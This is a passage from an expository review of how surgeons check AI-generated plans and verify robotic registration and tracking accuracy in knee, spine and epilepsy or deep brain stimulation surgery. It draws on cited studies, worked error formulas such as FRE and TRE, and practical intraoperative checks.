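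Arthritis makes segmentation harder. According to *Combined Edge Loss UNet for Optimized Segmentation in Total Knee Arthroplasty*, bone spurs, deformity and changes in bone density can make outlines too large or too small, and experts then have to correct them extensively. In *Three‐dimensional reconstruction of the knee joint*, 3 of 11 automatic MRI models of cadaver knees needed correction by hand, even though the team had left out knees with advanced arthritis. Automatic segmentation took 27 seconds, compared with 25 minutes when a person helped and 3.9 hours entirely by hand. Checking and correcting the outlines takes much less time than automatic segmentation saves.

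### An electrode path with a missing vessel

Some people have epilepsy that drugs do not control. To find where the seizures start, surgeons may place 8 to 14 thin electrodes in the brain, and each has to pass between blood vessels. Vakharia, Sparks and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Vascular Segmentation Methods on Stereotactic Trajectory Planning*, used planning software called EpiNav, which divides a path into 128 points and measures the distance *d* in millimetres from each point to the nearest vessel in its model. If every point is more than 3 mm from a vessel, the risk score is the average of

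(10 − *d*) / 7

A path 10 mm from the nearest vessel all the way along scores 0, and the score approaches 1 as the distance falls to 3 mm. If the path enters the 3 mm margin, the score becomes

1 + (1/128) × Σ (3 − *d*) / 3

where the sum covers the points inside the margin.

A path 64 mm long that stays 7 mm from every vessel in the model has a score of 0.43. If a vessel missing from the scan crosses that path 31 mm below the surface of the brain, the true score is about 1.05, but the screen still shows 0.43 and a clear path.

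Vakharia and colleagues tested such scores by planning electrodes for ten patients using vessels from MRI, then recalculating the scores using vessels from catheter angiography. In angiography, a doctor injects dye into the arteries and takes X-rays. It shows vessels less than 1 mm wide, but it is invasive and carries a risk of stroke. The MRI scores had almost no correlation with the angiography scores (R² of 0.003 or less), so a low MRI score did not show that the path was clear.

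Li, Vakharia and colleagues (2019), in *Stereoelectroencephalography electrode placement*, checked the final positions of 354 electrodes in 33 patients and found 166 places where an electrode met a vessel visible on the angiogram. Software detected 72% of these conflicts when it used vessel outlines from angiography, but only 8% and 4% when it used outlines from two types of MRI. Inspecting the same MRI scans by eye found only 12% and 8%. Even a careful surgeon can't find most of these vessels on MRI, so surgeons checking a plan also need to check which scan the vessel model came from.

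None of the 166 conflicts caused clinically significant bleeding. The typical vessel was 1.3 mm wide, and Li and colleagues suggest that planners could perhaps ignore vessels of 1 to 1.5 mm. But symptomatic bleeding follows only about 2–3% of these procedures, so there is a good chance of seeing no cases in 33 patients. MRI can also miss larger vessels. Vakharia and colleagues had to disregard vessels up to about 2 mm wide for one type of MRI, and up to about 4 mm for the other, before plans based on MRI scored as well as those based on angiography. Neither study shows that an electrode can safely hit a 3 mm vessel.

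Surgeons can scroll along the path through the original images, viewing slices at right angles to it. *How I do it*, a 2026 description of a robotic workflow, recommends checking the whole course of each electrode and entering at the crown of a fold in the brain's surface, away from the vessels between folds. That workflow uses contrast MRI, which may not show small vessels. In *Robot-assisted stereotactic electroencephalography using 3-dimensional intraoperative imaging and frameless registration tool*, two neurosurgeons plan the paths independently, which can catch oversights. The team also adjusts the paths using 3D angiography, which can reveal vessels that neither surgeon could otherwise see.

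### How often surgeons change the plan, and whether it helps

Surgeons change most default knee plans. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a study of 45 operations in which 91% of the default plans needed changes. In their own data on 5,409 plans, 39 surgeons made an average of 7.1 corrections to the manufacturer's plan, with each half-millimetre, half-degree or change of size counted as one correction. The team then trained separate AI models for each surgeon on that surgeon's earlier cases. On new cases, the AI plans needed an average of 3.8 corrections. These plans were for cutting guides made to fit the patient, not robots, but a robot's plan involves the same kinds of choices.

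Fewer corrections mean the AI's plan was closer to what the surgeon would have chosen, which is not necessarily best for the patient. If a surgeon habitually makes a poor choice, a model trained on that surgeon's plans will reproduce it. Surgeons may also check a proposal less carefully when it looks like their own work, which is a form of automation bias.

Some evidence suggests that the corrections are useful. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a study in which corrected plans predicted the implanted size in more than 90% of cases, compared with about 80% for default plans. Another study, of 50 operations, found that accepting the default plans would have led to significantly more changes during surgery. But the surgeon who corrects a plan usually also chooses the final implant, so a match between the two doesn't show that patients did better. Many corrections may only reflect surgeons' preferences.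 In *High intra- and inter-observer reliability of planning implant size*, surgeons planning the same knees agreed closely on implant size, but their agreement was good for only 6 of 12 other settings.

*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, reports that more recent AI tools predict the exact knee implant size in roughly 40–89% of cases and come within one size in 88–99.9%. Being within one size helps a hospital decide which implants to have ready, but the surgeon still has to choose the one that fits.

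*Agreement Between Automated Pedicle Screw Planning and Surgeon-Selected Implant Dimensions* (Herkner, Hans and colleagues, 2026) compared Brainlab software's automatic plans for spinal screws with the screws implanted in 103 patients. The surgeons chose screws that were 0.75 mm thicker on average. The average length was almost identical, but individual lengths differed widely from the plans, with about 95% of the differences estimated to fall within roughly 12 mm in either direction. The surgeons made these changes while planning, before they could feel the bone. Scans showed one breach, and no patient needed a screw replaced. The thicker screws therefore seem to have been reasonably safe, but the study didn't test whether they held better than the proposed ones would have.

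Automatic planning software sometimes places a screw where it would break through the bone wall. In *Development and Validation of Deep Learning Preoperative Planning Software*, this happened with 10 of 438 software-planned screws, each by less than 2 mm, and with none of the manually planned screws. All ten were in the lowest lumbar vertebra, so a surgeon using that software would know to check that vertebra most closely. *AI applications in lumbar and lumbosacral pedicle screw placement*, a review published in March 2026, covered 14 studies and found no prospective trials comparing AI planning with conventional methods.

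The clearest evidence that changing a plan can help a patient comes from deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. De Laurentis, Thobois and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of electrophysiological microrecording versus automatic MR-based segmentation*, studied 78 patients who had electrodes placed with the NeuroMate robot. The target was the subthalamic nucleus, which is about 6 mm long along the electrode's path. During surgery, a neurosurgeon used an automatic MRI outline of the nucleus to choose the best of several test paths. A neurologist chose separately, using electrical recordings from the brain. They picked the same path for 133 of 156 electrodes (85%), but the two methods' estimates of where the nucleus's edge lay could differ by up to about 2.75 mm, nearly half its length.

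The team then passed a test current through 132 of the 133 paths both doctors had agreed on. In 13 cases, about 10%, the current caused side effects at a low strength. This revealed a problem that neither the outline nor the recordings had shown, and the team moved the electrode to another path.

Studies of newer AI-predicted targets are still small. Wu, Buonanno and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for STN-DBS Surgical Planning in Parkinson’s Disease*, tested commercial software that predicts a target from the results of earlier patients. In eight patients, the software's targets differed significantly from the surgeons' in depth and from front to back, but not from side to side. Eight patients are too few to establish that the two methods agree from side to side.

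Experts also disagree with plans made by other people. In *Anatomy-driven multiple trajectory planning (ADMTP) of intracranial electrodes for epilepsy surgery*, a neurosurgeon who didn't know where the plans came from rejected 30% of the electrode paths planned by computer and 30% of those planned by hand. Many were rejected because they crossed a fold in the brain, which many centres accept. A surgeon who changes an automatic plan may be applying a local rule that the software was never given.

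### Heat maps, confidence figures and risk maps

Researchers have proposed several aids for checking AI plans. A heat map colours the parts of a scan that most influenced the AI's output. Cho and colleagues suggest adapting heat maps from diagnostic imaging to show why software chose a particular path. A confidence figure estimates how likely the output is to be right, and a low figure could prompt the surgeon to check the case by hand.

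Neither a heat map nor a single confidence figure would reliably catch the faulty knee outline. A heat map would probably highlight the end of the thigh bone whether the outline was right or 2 mm out. A single confidence figure for the whole bone could stay high when only one patch was doubtful, just as the Dice score does. Colouring the outline by local uncertainty would be more useful, because it would show the surgeon which slices to examine. The colours would also have to be calibrated. Where the software gives a 90% chance that the edge is within 1 mm, it should be right about 90% of the time, even in badly worn knees. Researchers have tested explanations on people judging registration, but a plan is harder to judge because it often has no single right answer.

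A heat map or uncertainty display can't show a vessel that was missed by the scan it was made from. General knowledge of anatomy can help, because many vessels run in the folds of the brain. When Li and colleagues set the software to avoid the folds as well as the visible vessels, its detection of conflicts rose from 4% to 30% with contrast MRI and from 72% to 83% with angiography. But doctors sometimes need to place an electrode deep in a fold, because the abnormal tissue causing the seizures may be there.

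Frisken, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating Uncertainty Into Path Planning for Minimally Invasive Robotic Neurosurgery*, proposed a way to plan paths that allows for both uncertain outlines and predicted brain shift. A simplified calculation shows why it helps to combine them. Suppose the edge of a vessel is uncertain by 0.5 mm and its position after brain shift by 2 mm, both as standard deviations. If the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is

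√(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 mm

Almost all of the uncertainty in the vessel's position comes from brain shift, so outlining the vessel more precisely would barely help. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 7% chance that the vessel is at least 3 mm closer to the path than planned, enough to use up EpiNav's whole margin. The result depends heavily on how well the software predicts the shift. If the predicted uncertainty is too large, the map may rule out every usable path.

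*Multimodal risk-based path planning for neurosurgical interventions* (Kunz, Gerst and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that projects risk onto a picture of the skin or the brain's surface so that a surgeon can compare entry points. Clinical experts judged the tool relevant to their work, but this doesn't show that surgeons using it would catch more faulty plans.

| Aid | What it gives the surgeon | Where it exists |
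|---|---|---|
| Automatic outlines and screw plans | Editable outlines, paths and sizes | Commercial products, including Brainlab Elements |
| AI target for brain stimulation | A target point on the patient's MRI | Commercial software that Wu and colleagues used on trial |
| Vessel distances and risk score | The clearance along each electrode path | EpiNav, university software used to plan real operations |
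| Risk map on the skin or brain surface | A comparison of possible entry points | Research tool by Kunz and colleagues |
| Outline uncertainty combined with brain shift | Areas for the path to avoid | Research by Frisken and colleagues |
| Heat maps and confidence figures for plans | Reasons for a proposal, or its reliability | Largely concepts, according to Cho and colleagues |

### When the plan changes during surgery

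In *Comparable clinical outcomes but different postoperative Dynamic Alignment of the Knee (DyAK)*, a 2026 study of Mako operations, the surgeons revised the plan after removing bone spurs and measuring the gaps between the bones, but kept the implant's angles within set limits. In *New measurement technique for restoration of the trochlear offset*, another Mako team allowed no more than 10° of flexion, or forward tilt, in the thigh implant. Software could easily flag a revised plan that breaks such limits, but the surgeon would need to be able to override the warning. For example, *Intraoperative robot-guided femoral osteotomy during robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient with a deformed thigh bone whose surgeons deliberately planned 22° of flexion.

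In that operation, the surgeons found a problem only when they fitted the trial implant. The measured gaps were about 20 mm with the knee both straight and bent, but the knee stopped 20° short of straightening. The surgeons looked into the joint and saw the plastic insert hitting the front of the thigh implant. Removing more bone from the end of the thigh bone could have made the knee unstable, so they planned a wedge-shaped cut higher up to reduce the deformity, adapting the robot's knee-planning software for a different kind of operation.

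When the plan changes during an operation, the surgeon rarely has time to repeat every check. The patient, side and scan are the same, so the surgeon can concentrate on what has changed. Displaying the old and new plans together, with the differences in millimetres and degrees, would make this easier. The surgeon can also predict the effect of a change. For example, moving the cut at the end of the thigh bone 2 mm deeper should widen the gap by about 2 mm when the knee is straight and hardly alter it when the knee is bent. If the screen shows something else, another setting may have changed too. After any change, the surgeon needs to check clearance again, because an adjustment that corrects a gap can make the implant cut into the front of the thigh bone.

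These checks suit plans that change occasionally and can be approved after each change. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system that generates the robot's next step as the operation proceeds. The researchers trained its AI model, which handles images and text, on data from 21 robotic knee operations. The model combines the patient's scans and planned cuts with live video, tracking data and the robot's state, then issues commands with numerical settings to move to a position, align with a plane or cut. Built-in rules block commands that are unsafe or out of order, such as a cut before the blade is aligned.

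People can read these commands, which is an advantage over a system that produces only motor signals. But a command to cut doesn't explain why the robot will make the cut, and a correctly formed command can still carry out a wrong plan. The model produces a command in about 0.3 seconds, so having a surgeon approve each one would slow the robot considerably. It would be more practical for the robot to pause before each of the six cuts and show the surgeon how far the aligned blade is from the approved plane. Lu and colleagues do not report testing the system with surgeons supervising it.

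They tested it seven times on an artificial knee. Four of the six cuts succeeded every time, but the shin-bone cut and a small sloping cut at the back of the thigh bone each succeeded only four times, so at most four of the seven runs got all six cuts right. Even seven successes out of seven would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 35%, by the same calculation used for clinical trials. The stated limit for success was also lenient because it applied to the average error over all six surfaces, so five cuts that were 1 mm out and one that was 4 mm out would just pass.

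The model's average success fell from 86% to 68% without the scans and planned cuts, and to 12% without the live data. The cuts therefore depended more on live data than on anything a surgeon could have reviewed before the operation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that sensor drift or a briefly hidden marker could disrupt the system. If robots come to work this way, the plan approved in advance will determine less of what they do, and surgeons will have to rely more on checking registration and tracking during the operation.

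## Checking registration and tracking

An approved plan is a set of positions on a scan. The robot can use it only after registration has matched the scan to the patient on the table, and the match must then stay accurate through an hour or more of pushing, drilling and hammering. Faults in registration or tracking are hard to notice because the robot still moves smoothly when it is going to the wrong place.

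### Four ways to register

In point registration, the surgeon marks several points on the scan and touches the same points on the patient with a tracked pointer. The points can be natural features of the bone, stickers on the skin or small screws in the skull. Using natural features takes a few minutes and adds no radiation, but a bump on a bone has no exact centre, so the surgeon may touch a slightly different spot from the one on the scan. Screws have exact centres, but someone has to insert them before the scan. Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, recalls that a group at Dartmouth aimed for an error of 1 mm in brain surgery in 1986 but achieved 5 mm. Fitzpatrick's group at Vanderbilt University put markers into the skull instead and achieved an average error below 1 mm in a trial of 102 patients in 1994 and 1995.

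In surface matching, as in a typical knee replacement, the software fits the model to many spots that the surgeon touches on the exposed bone. *Automatic image registration on intraoperative CBCT compared to Surface Matching registration* (Frisk, Burström and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical routine for the spine. The surgeon touches three points to show the software which vertebra it is and which way it faces, then 17 more to map its surface. This takes several minutes and uses the CT scan from before the operation, so it adds no radiation. The surgeon can check whether any of the dots on the model float above the bone. But the dots can all lie on the surface of the wrong vertebra, because neighbouring vertebrae have similar shapes. If the surgeon touches only a smooth, flat area, the model can also slide along it and still fit, so the points need to include ridges and surfaces that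 face different ways.

The third method uses a scan taken on the operating table. The team places a small frame beside the wound. It has reflective balls that the camera can see and metal beads that show up on the scan. The software uses both to link the scan to the camera, so nobody has to touch the bone. The scan also shows the spine as it lies during surgery. This matters because spinal alignment often differs between face-up and face-down scans, in every region and regardless of the patient's condition, as Wessels, Komm and colleagues (2021) found in *Spinal alignment shift between supine and prone CT imaging occurs frequently*. However, the team has to bring in the scanner and remove metal retractors that would spoil the images. The patient also receives more radiation, although the new scan can sometimes replace the one before surgery.

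Frisk and colleagues compared surface matching with a scan taken on the operating table in the same patients. They put three tiny screws into the registered vertebra, touched the screw heads with a pointer and measured how far they were from where the system showed them. The average error was 1.94 mm with surface matching and 1.20 mm with the scan. Brainlab makes both products, and its staff were on the team. The screws were in the same vertebra as the tracking marker, so the measurements don't include error from movement between vertebrae.

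Those averages come from 42 sets of measurements. The team left out eight patients because of missing data or faults such as a match to the wrong vertebra or a displaced marker. Among the outliers, the error reached 49.5 mm with surface matching and 28 mm with the scan. Excluding such cases makes sense for comparing how precise the two methods are when they work, but surgeons most need to catch these cases. In three more patients, the scanner images were too poor for the software to find the frame. The team solved this in later operations by using a sharper setting with a higher dose.

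The fourth method matches one or more flat X-ray images to the CT scan. The software estimates where the vertebra is, calculates the X-ray image the CT would produce from that position, and compares it with the real one. It then adjusts the estimate and repeats until the two images match as closely as possible. A pair of X-rays takes little time and uses much less radiation than a three-dimensional scan. But if the first estimate is too far off, the software can settle on a wrong position because the images match better there than at any nearby position, as Unberath, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Impact of Machine Learning on 2D/3D Registration for Image-guided Interventions*. Someone therefore usually has to provide a good starting position by hand.

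A single X-ray image also contains little information about depth. Suppose the X-ray source is 1,000 mm from the detector and 600 mm from a vertebra 40 mm wide. The vertebra casts a shadow 66.7 mm wide. If the software places the vertebra 5 mm too far from the source, the calculated shadow is 66.1 mm wide, so each edge is off by less than 0.3 mm and the calculated image seems to match the X-ray. A sideways error of 5 mm would move the whole shadow by more than 8 mm. A second X-ray from another angle shows the depth error as a sideways shift, which the software can detect. Yet 38 of the 48 machine-learning studies that Unberath and colleagues reviewed used a single view, and only four dealt with checking the result.

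The surgeon can check this kind of registration by looking at the calculated image laid over the real one, but the overlay gives no measurement, and people often misjudge it. Software has not solved this problem. Cho and colleagues cite an automatic check by Varnavas and colleagues that failed in more than 6% of cases, even in the one application it was designed for.

### What the figure on the screen measures

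After a point registration, the system usually displays a figure in millimetres, which surgeons can easily mistake for the robot's accuracy at the site where they are about to operate.

Engineers call the points used for registration fiducials, and they distinguish three errors:

- Fiducial localisation error (FLE) is the distance between where a registration point really is and where the surgeon or the software located it.
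- Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the mismatch left at those points after the software has fitted the two sets together. This is the figure on the screen.
- Target registration error (TRE) is the distance between where the system places a surgical target and where the target really is.

The software looks for the rotation *R* and the shift *t* that make the FRE as small as possible:

FRE² = (1/*N*) × Σ |*R* *x*ᵢ + *t* − *y*ᵢ|²

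Here *N* is the number of points, *x*ᵢ is the position of point *i* on the scan, and *y*ᵢ is its position on the patient. If a target is at *p* on the scan and its true position on the patient is *q*, the TRE is |*R* *p* + *t* − *q*|. The system can't calculate this because *q* is unknown, and the surgeon uses navigation to estimate it.

In 1998 Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer published two formulas that relate these errors. They apply to averages of the squared errors over many registrations:

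FRE² = (1 − 2/*N*) × FLE²

TRE² ≈ (FLE²/*N*) × [1 + ⅓ × (*d*₁²/*f*₁² + *d*₂²/*f*₂² + *d*₃²/*f*₃²)]

The second formula uses three perpendicular axes through the centre of the registration points, aligned with the directions in which the points are most and least spread out. The distances from the target to each axis are *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, and the typical (root-mean-square) distances from the registration points to the same axes are *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃.

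The first formula holds because the software can adjust the fit in six ways, with three shifts and three turns. *N* points have 3*N* coordinates, so the fit absorbs 6/(3*N*), or 2/*N*, of the squared error, and the rest appears as FRE. In the second formula, the 1 inside the brackets comes from the error in the shift, which is the same everywhere. The other terms come from the error in the turn, whose effect grows with distance from the points.

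Suppose the surgeon touches four points and the FLE is 1 mm. The expected FRE² is (1 − 2/4) × 1², or 0.5, so the screen will typically show about 0.71 mm. This formula doesn't include the target's position, so the figure is the same wherever the surgeon plans to operate. At the centre of the four points, every *d* is zero and the TRE is √(1/4), or 0.5 mm. At a target twice as far from each axis as the points are, every *d*²/*f*² is 4, so the TRE is √(5/4), or 1.1 mm. If the four points are the corners of a triangular pyramid with 50 mm edges, this target is about 61 mm from their centre.

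Using more points improves the real accuracy but makes the figure on the screen worse, as the table shows for an FLE of 1 mm.

| Points touched | Expected FRE (mm) | TRE at the centre (mm) | TRE where *d*/*f* is 2 on each axis (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved that, to a close approximation, FRE gives no information about TRE in an individual patient, for a given system with a given level of random localisation error. A surgeon therefore can't take an unusually low FRE as a sign of an unusually good registration. In a simulation of 100,000 registrations, with four points on top of the head and a target near the base of the skull, the correlation between FRE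 and TRE was 0.004. Fitzpatrick suggests that people believe in a correlation partly because they mix results from systems with different levels of localisation error. Systems with poor localisation have high values of both FRE and TRE, so the two appear correlated when results from different systems are combined.

The displayed figure is still useful for spotting faults. A value much higher than usual can mean that a marker has moved or that something in the system has broken, though a low value means only that the system seems to be working normally. Engineers can also average the squared FRE over many registrations, multiply by *N*/(*N* − 2) to estimate FLE², and put the result into the TRE formula. This gives the system's typical accuracy at a chosen target, a figure that a hospital could reasonably request from the manufacturer.

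Some systems highlight the point with the largest mismatch. It is usually better to touch this point again than to delete it. In Fitzpatrick's simulations, deleting the worst point reduced the average FRE but increased the average TRE, because the fit then used fewer points. For the same reason, the surgeon should use as many points as is practical. The surgeon should also spread them widely, avoid placing them in a line and centre them on the target.

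The formulas assume that the errors are random and independent, but in patients they often are not. If the head clamp drags the scalp 3 mm to one side and the skin stickers move with it, the points still fit perfectly, but the target is 3 mm off. *Influence of surgical position and registration methods on clinical accuracy* notes that tests on plastic heads leave out this kind of distortion. A pointer resting on cartilage, or a match to the wrong vertebra, can also produce a low error figure even though the registration is wrong.

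An FLE of 1 mm is optimistic too. *Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery*, a study of 12 patients, found errors of 0.5–2.0 mm in locating landmarks on the scan and 1.6–3.0 mm in touching them on the patient. The FLE in the formulas combines both errors, so it would be about 1.7–3.6 mm. With four points, the more distant target in the example would then be out by 1.9–4.0 mm on average. In *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants*, Shamir and Joskowicz (2011) reported that, for realistic kinds of localisation error, the TRE that the formula predicts is uncorrelated with the true TRE in individual cases.

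The direct way to measure TRE is to leave a known point out of the registration and see how far off it is. Mongen and Willems (2019), in *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration*, did this in 11 patients by sticking an extra marker on the scalp where they expected the operation to begin. Their result applies to the scalp, and the error could be larger at a target deep in the brain. An October 2026 study of a new marker frame, *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, also kept its three test points out of the registration, but they were on the frame itself, where accuracy is easier to achieve than on a bone some distance away.

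### From registration error to a misplaced screw

Registration is only one source of error. The camera has to follow the bone, and the arm has to reach the position it calculates. Suppose that tracking and the arm each add 0.5 mm, which are round figures chosen for illustration. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so at the more distant target the total is

√(1.12² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.3 mm

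A screw 6 mm thick in a pedicle 8 mm wide has 1 mm of room on each side, which is less than the typical error of 1.3 mm. But that error is a distance in three dimensions, and only the part that runs across the pedicle can cause a breach through the side. If the error is equally likely in every direction and follows a bell curve, the sideways part exceeds 1 mm for about 19% of screws, and half of these go towards the spinal canal.

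Surgeons can reduce the total error more by choosing better registration points than by using a more precise arm, although manufacturers often advertise the arm's precision. Reducing the arm's error from 0.5 mm to 0.1 mm lowers the total only from 1.32 to 1.23 mm. Centring the registration points on the target lowers it to 0.87 mm at no extra cost.

Real operations introduce further errors. Cunningham, Brooks and McAfee (2021), in *Accuracy of Robotic-Assisted Spinal Surgery*, found that tracking cameras are accurate to 0.1 mm or better and that laboratory systems using them achieve 0.1–0.5 mm, whereas robotic spine operations leave implants 1.5–6.0 mm from their planned positions. Some of the difference comes from errors in locating the tools. *CT-Navigated Spinal Instrumentations*, a 2022 study, measured an average TRE of 0.87 mm, but the screws deviated by more than that. It also cites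 a manufacturer's bench tests in which the system's measurements of tool position were wrong by up to 2.3 mm. Even if the bone is perfectly registered, a drill can be in the wrong place because the software has miscalculated the position of the drill's tip.

Publications differ on how much error surgeons can accept, with limits ranging from less than 1 mm to 3 mm. Huber, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Localising under the drape*, write that placing pedicle screws requires precision of less than a millimetre. Frisk and colleagues consider average errors of 1.20 and 1.94 mm acceptable in the spine. *A cadaveric precision and accuracy analysis of augmented reality* cites a regulatory requirement of less than 3 mm. For brain electrodes, *BrainStereo*, a 2025 study of planning software, treats a difference of 0.82 mm at the target as good enough.

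These figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the cadaver study, the screw tips were on average 1.98 mm from the plan, yet only 1 of 113 implants broke through the pedicle wall by more than 2 mm. Tip error includes errors in depth, and the tip lies beyond the narrowest part of the pedicle. But requiring an average error below 3 mm does not ensure that a particular screw with 1 mm to spare will stay inside the bone. Surgeons need to compare the expected error with the room in each patient's bone. Neck pedicles are often so narrow that even a screw 3.5 mm thick has less than 1 mm on each side.

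A knee cut usually allows a little more error, but its angle matters as well as its depth. If the registered surface of the shin bone is 2 mm too high on one side and correct on the other side, 60 mm away, the cut will tilt by about 1.9°. That is most of the 3° error that trials of knee robots have commonly allowed.

### How accuracy is lost during the operation

A registration that was accurate at the start can become wrong later. *Guidelines for navigation-assisted spine surgery* calls this image drift, meaning the image no longer matches the patient's position.

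The simplest cause of error is a knocked marker. An elbow, a retractor or a tug on the drape can turn the marker slightly on its pin. The software treats this as a movement of the bone, and the robot adjusts its position to match. A turn of 1° is almost impossible to see, but it shifts the calculated position of a target 100 mm away by about 1.7 mm. Loose pins in soft bone can have the same effect without anyone touching the marker.

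In the spine, one vertebra can move relative to the vertebra that carries the marker. Friedlander, Külling and colleagues measured this movement in a cadaver's neck (*Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement*, 2026). They fixed a small marker to every vertebra and had a robot push on one vertebra at a time with 30 newtons, about the force needed to place a screw. When the robot pushed on the third vertebra, that vertebra moved 2.8 mm and the one above it moved 2.0 mm. A navigation system with its marker on the upper vertebra would have shown the 2.0 mm and missed the remaining 0.8 mm. On average, the missed movement was 0.6 mm when the marker was one vertebra away, 1.2 mm at two and 1.5 mm at three.

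A hidden error of 1.2 mm would raise the total in the earlier example from 1.3 mm to 1.8 mm. The effect is probably smaller lower in the spine, which is stiffer than the neck. In the neck, it may explain why navigation has been disappointing. Friedlander and colleagues cite a review of about 14,000 neck screws in which surgeons placed 85% of screws accurately when working by hand and 83% when using navigation.

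One remedy is to hold the vertebra still. Friedlander and colleagues used a two-armed robot, with one arm gripping a tool anchored in the vertebra while the other did the work. This reduced the hidden error to 0.38, 0.69 and 1.04 mm at the three distances. In a second experiment, they tracked each vertebra separately as well as gripping it, and none of 36 screws ended more than 2 mm or 2° from the plan. The size of the benefit is uncertain because different surgeons had placed the comparison screws in different cadavers, and some members of the team worked for the robot's maker.

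Systems that track each vertebra are also reaching the market. The FDA cleared Medtronic's Stealth AXiS system in February 2026, and Medtronic's *Innovation revolves around a new AXiS* describes a function that shows individual vertebrae moving during surgery. According to the stated use in Innolitics' *Stealth AXiS Surgical System with Stealth AXiS Spine clinical application* (2026), the system still depends on a rigid structure, such as a vertebra, that the surgeon can identify on a scan. In effect, it treats the spine as several rigid pieces instead of one, so the surgeon has to be sure that the match is right for each piece.

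Breathing moves the spine, and a distant marker may not move with the vertebra under the drill. Huber and colleagues drilled into the spine of a living pig while following its breathing with several markers. An infrared marker 33 cm from the drilling site tracked the motion inconsistently, while a printed tag 25 cm away more closely matched a tag clamped to the spine. *Robot-assisted pedicle screw placement by using optical navigation*, a study published in April 2026, lists several possible remedies. The robot can follow a marker on the vertebra itself, drill only at the end of each breath out, or predict the movement with a mathematical model. A surgeon can check whether the compensation works by resting the pointer on the bone through a full breath and watching on the screen whether the pointer appears to sink into the bone or lift off it.

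Cameras also lose sight of markers. In the pig experiment, the surgeon repeatedly blocked the camera's view, so the infrared marker was visible only 77.3% of the time. Losing sight of a marker completely is inconvenient but fairly safe if the robot stops. A partly covered or bloodstained reflective ball is more dangerous because the camera may still calculate a position that is slightly wrong. Camera distance matters less. Cunningham and colleagues report that moving one common camera from 6 to 8 feet away nearly triples the error along its line of sight, but only to a maximum of 0.25 mm.

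Brain shift can move the target while the registration stays perfect, so neither touching a landmark on the skull nor checking a marker on the bone can reveal it. During open surgery for a tumour, the surface of the brain may sink by a centimetre or more. The shift is usually much smaller when a surgeon places an electrode through a narrow hole, but it can still matter for a target only 6 mm long. Surgeons limit it by keeping the hole small, sealing it and positioning the head so that less fluid drains out.

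### Choosing a check and knowing when to repeat it

The most useful routine check is to touch a recognisable landmark with the pointer, although a good match shows only that the system is accurate near that landmark. The surgeon needs to choose a corner or the tip of a ridge, because on a flat surface the pointer will still appear to touch the bone if the registration has slipped sideways by several millimetres.

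During the operation, knee surgeons return to reference points called bone checkpoints. Each is a small pin or a marked spot, one in the thigh bone and one in the shin bone. They are placed outside the area to be cut because the saw will remove many of the natural landmarks. A checkpoint precisely tests whether the marker has moved, but if the registration was wrong when the system recorded the checkpoint, the test will still pass every time.

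A second marker on the same bone can allow continuous checks for marker movement. The distance and angle between the two markers should never change, so a change means that at least one has moved. A patent application, *Detection of Unintentional Movement of a Reference Marker and Automatic Re-Registration*, describes a system that records the distance and angle at registration, calculates any later shift and uses preset limits to decide whether to register again automatically. Automatic correction saves time, but the surgeon would want to know about it, because a marker that has come loose once may do so again.

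| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Touching a landmark that shows on the scan | A poor registration or a moved marker | Sideways slips on a flat surface; brain shift |
| Returning to a bone checkpoint | A moved marker | A registration that was wrong from the start |
| Comparing two markers on one bone | A moved marker, as soon as it moves | A registration that was wrong from the start; movement of another vertebra |
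| Taking a new scan | The present position of bone, tools and, with suitable imaging, brain | Anything that moves after the scan |

The place of the check matters as much as its type, because touching bone right beside the marker may not reveal that the marker has turned, even when the turn causes a large error further away. *Technique for Validation of Intraoperative Navigation in Minimally Invasive Spine Surgery* describes a simple solution for operations through small cuts, where the surgeon can see few natural landmarks. Before the scan, the surgeon fixes a needle in a spinous process, the ridge of bone at the back of a vertebra, so that all the planned screws lie between the needle and the marker. The surgeon then places the probe on the needle before inserting each screw, which takes only seconds. The check has caught inaccurate navigation and led to new scans, and the senior surgeon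 has had no misplaced screws since adopting it. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many screws would have been misplaced without the check.

In spine surgery, checking before each screw is sensible because the previous screw may have moved the bone. *CT-Navigated Spinal Instrumentations* also recommends this, with small reference screws as landmarks. In knee surgery, the natural times to check are before the first cut on each bone and after any heavy hammering. In all three kinds of surgery, the team should repeat the check after moving the patient, the table or a retractor, after anyone bumps a marker, and whenever the bone feels different from what the screen shows. That last sign is easy to dismiss, but a drill that meets hard bone where the plan shows soft bone may be the first evidence that the registration is wrong.

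When a check fails, the surgeon first has to find the cause. The pointer may be bent or its reflective balls dirty, so it makes sense to clean the balls and test the pointer on a known reference spot. If the pointer is good and the checkpoint is out of place, the marker has moved. Pushing it back by eye won't restore its old position, so the surgeon has to secure it firmly and register again. If the checkpoint is right but the landmark is wrong, the registration was probably bad from the beginning, and the surgeon also needs to check any cuts already made or screws already placed.

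The mismatch a surgeon should accept depends on the room for error. A difference of 1 mm may be tolerable for a knee cut but too much for a narrow pedicle. The pointer has its own error, so even a perfect-looking check can't prove accuracy much below a millimetre. If a new registration fails the same check, the safest choice is usually to take a new scan or use ordinary instruments. Registering a knee again after the first cuts can be difficult because they have removed some of the surface the software needs.

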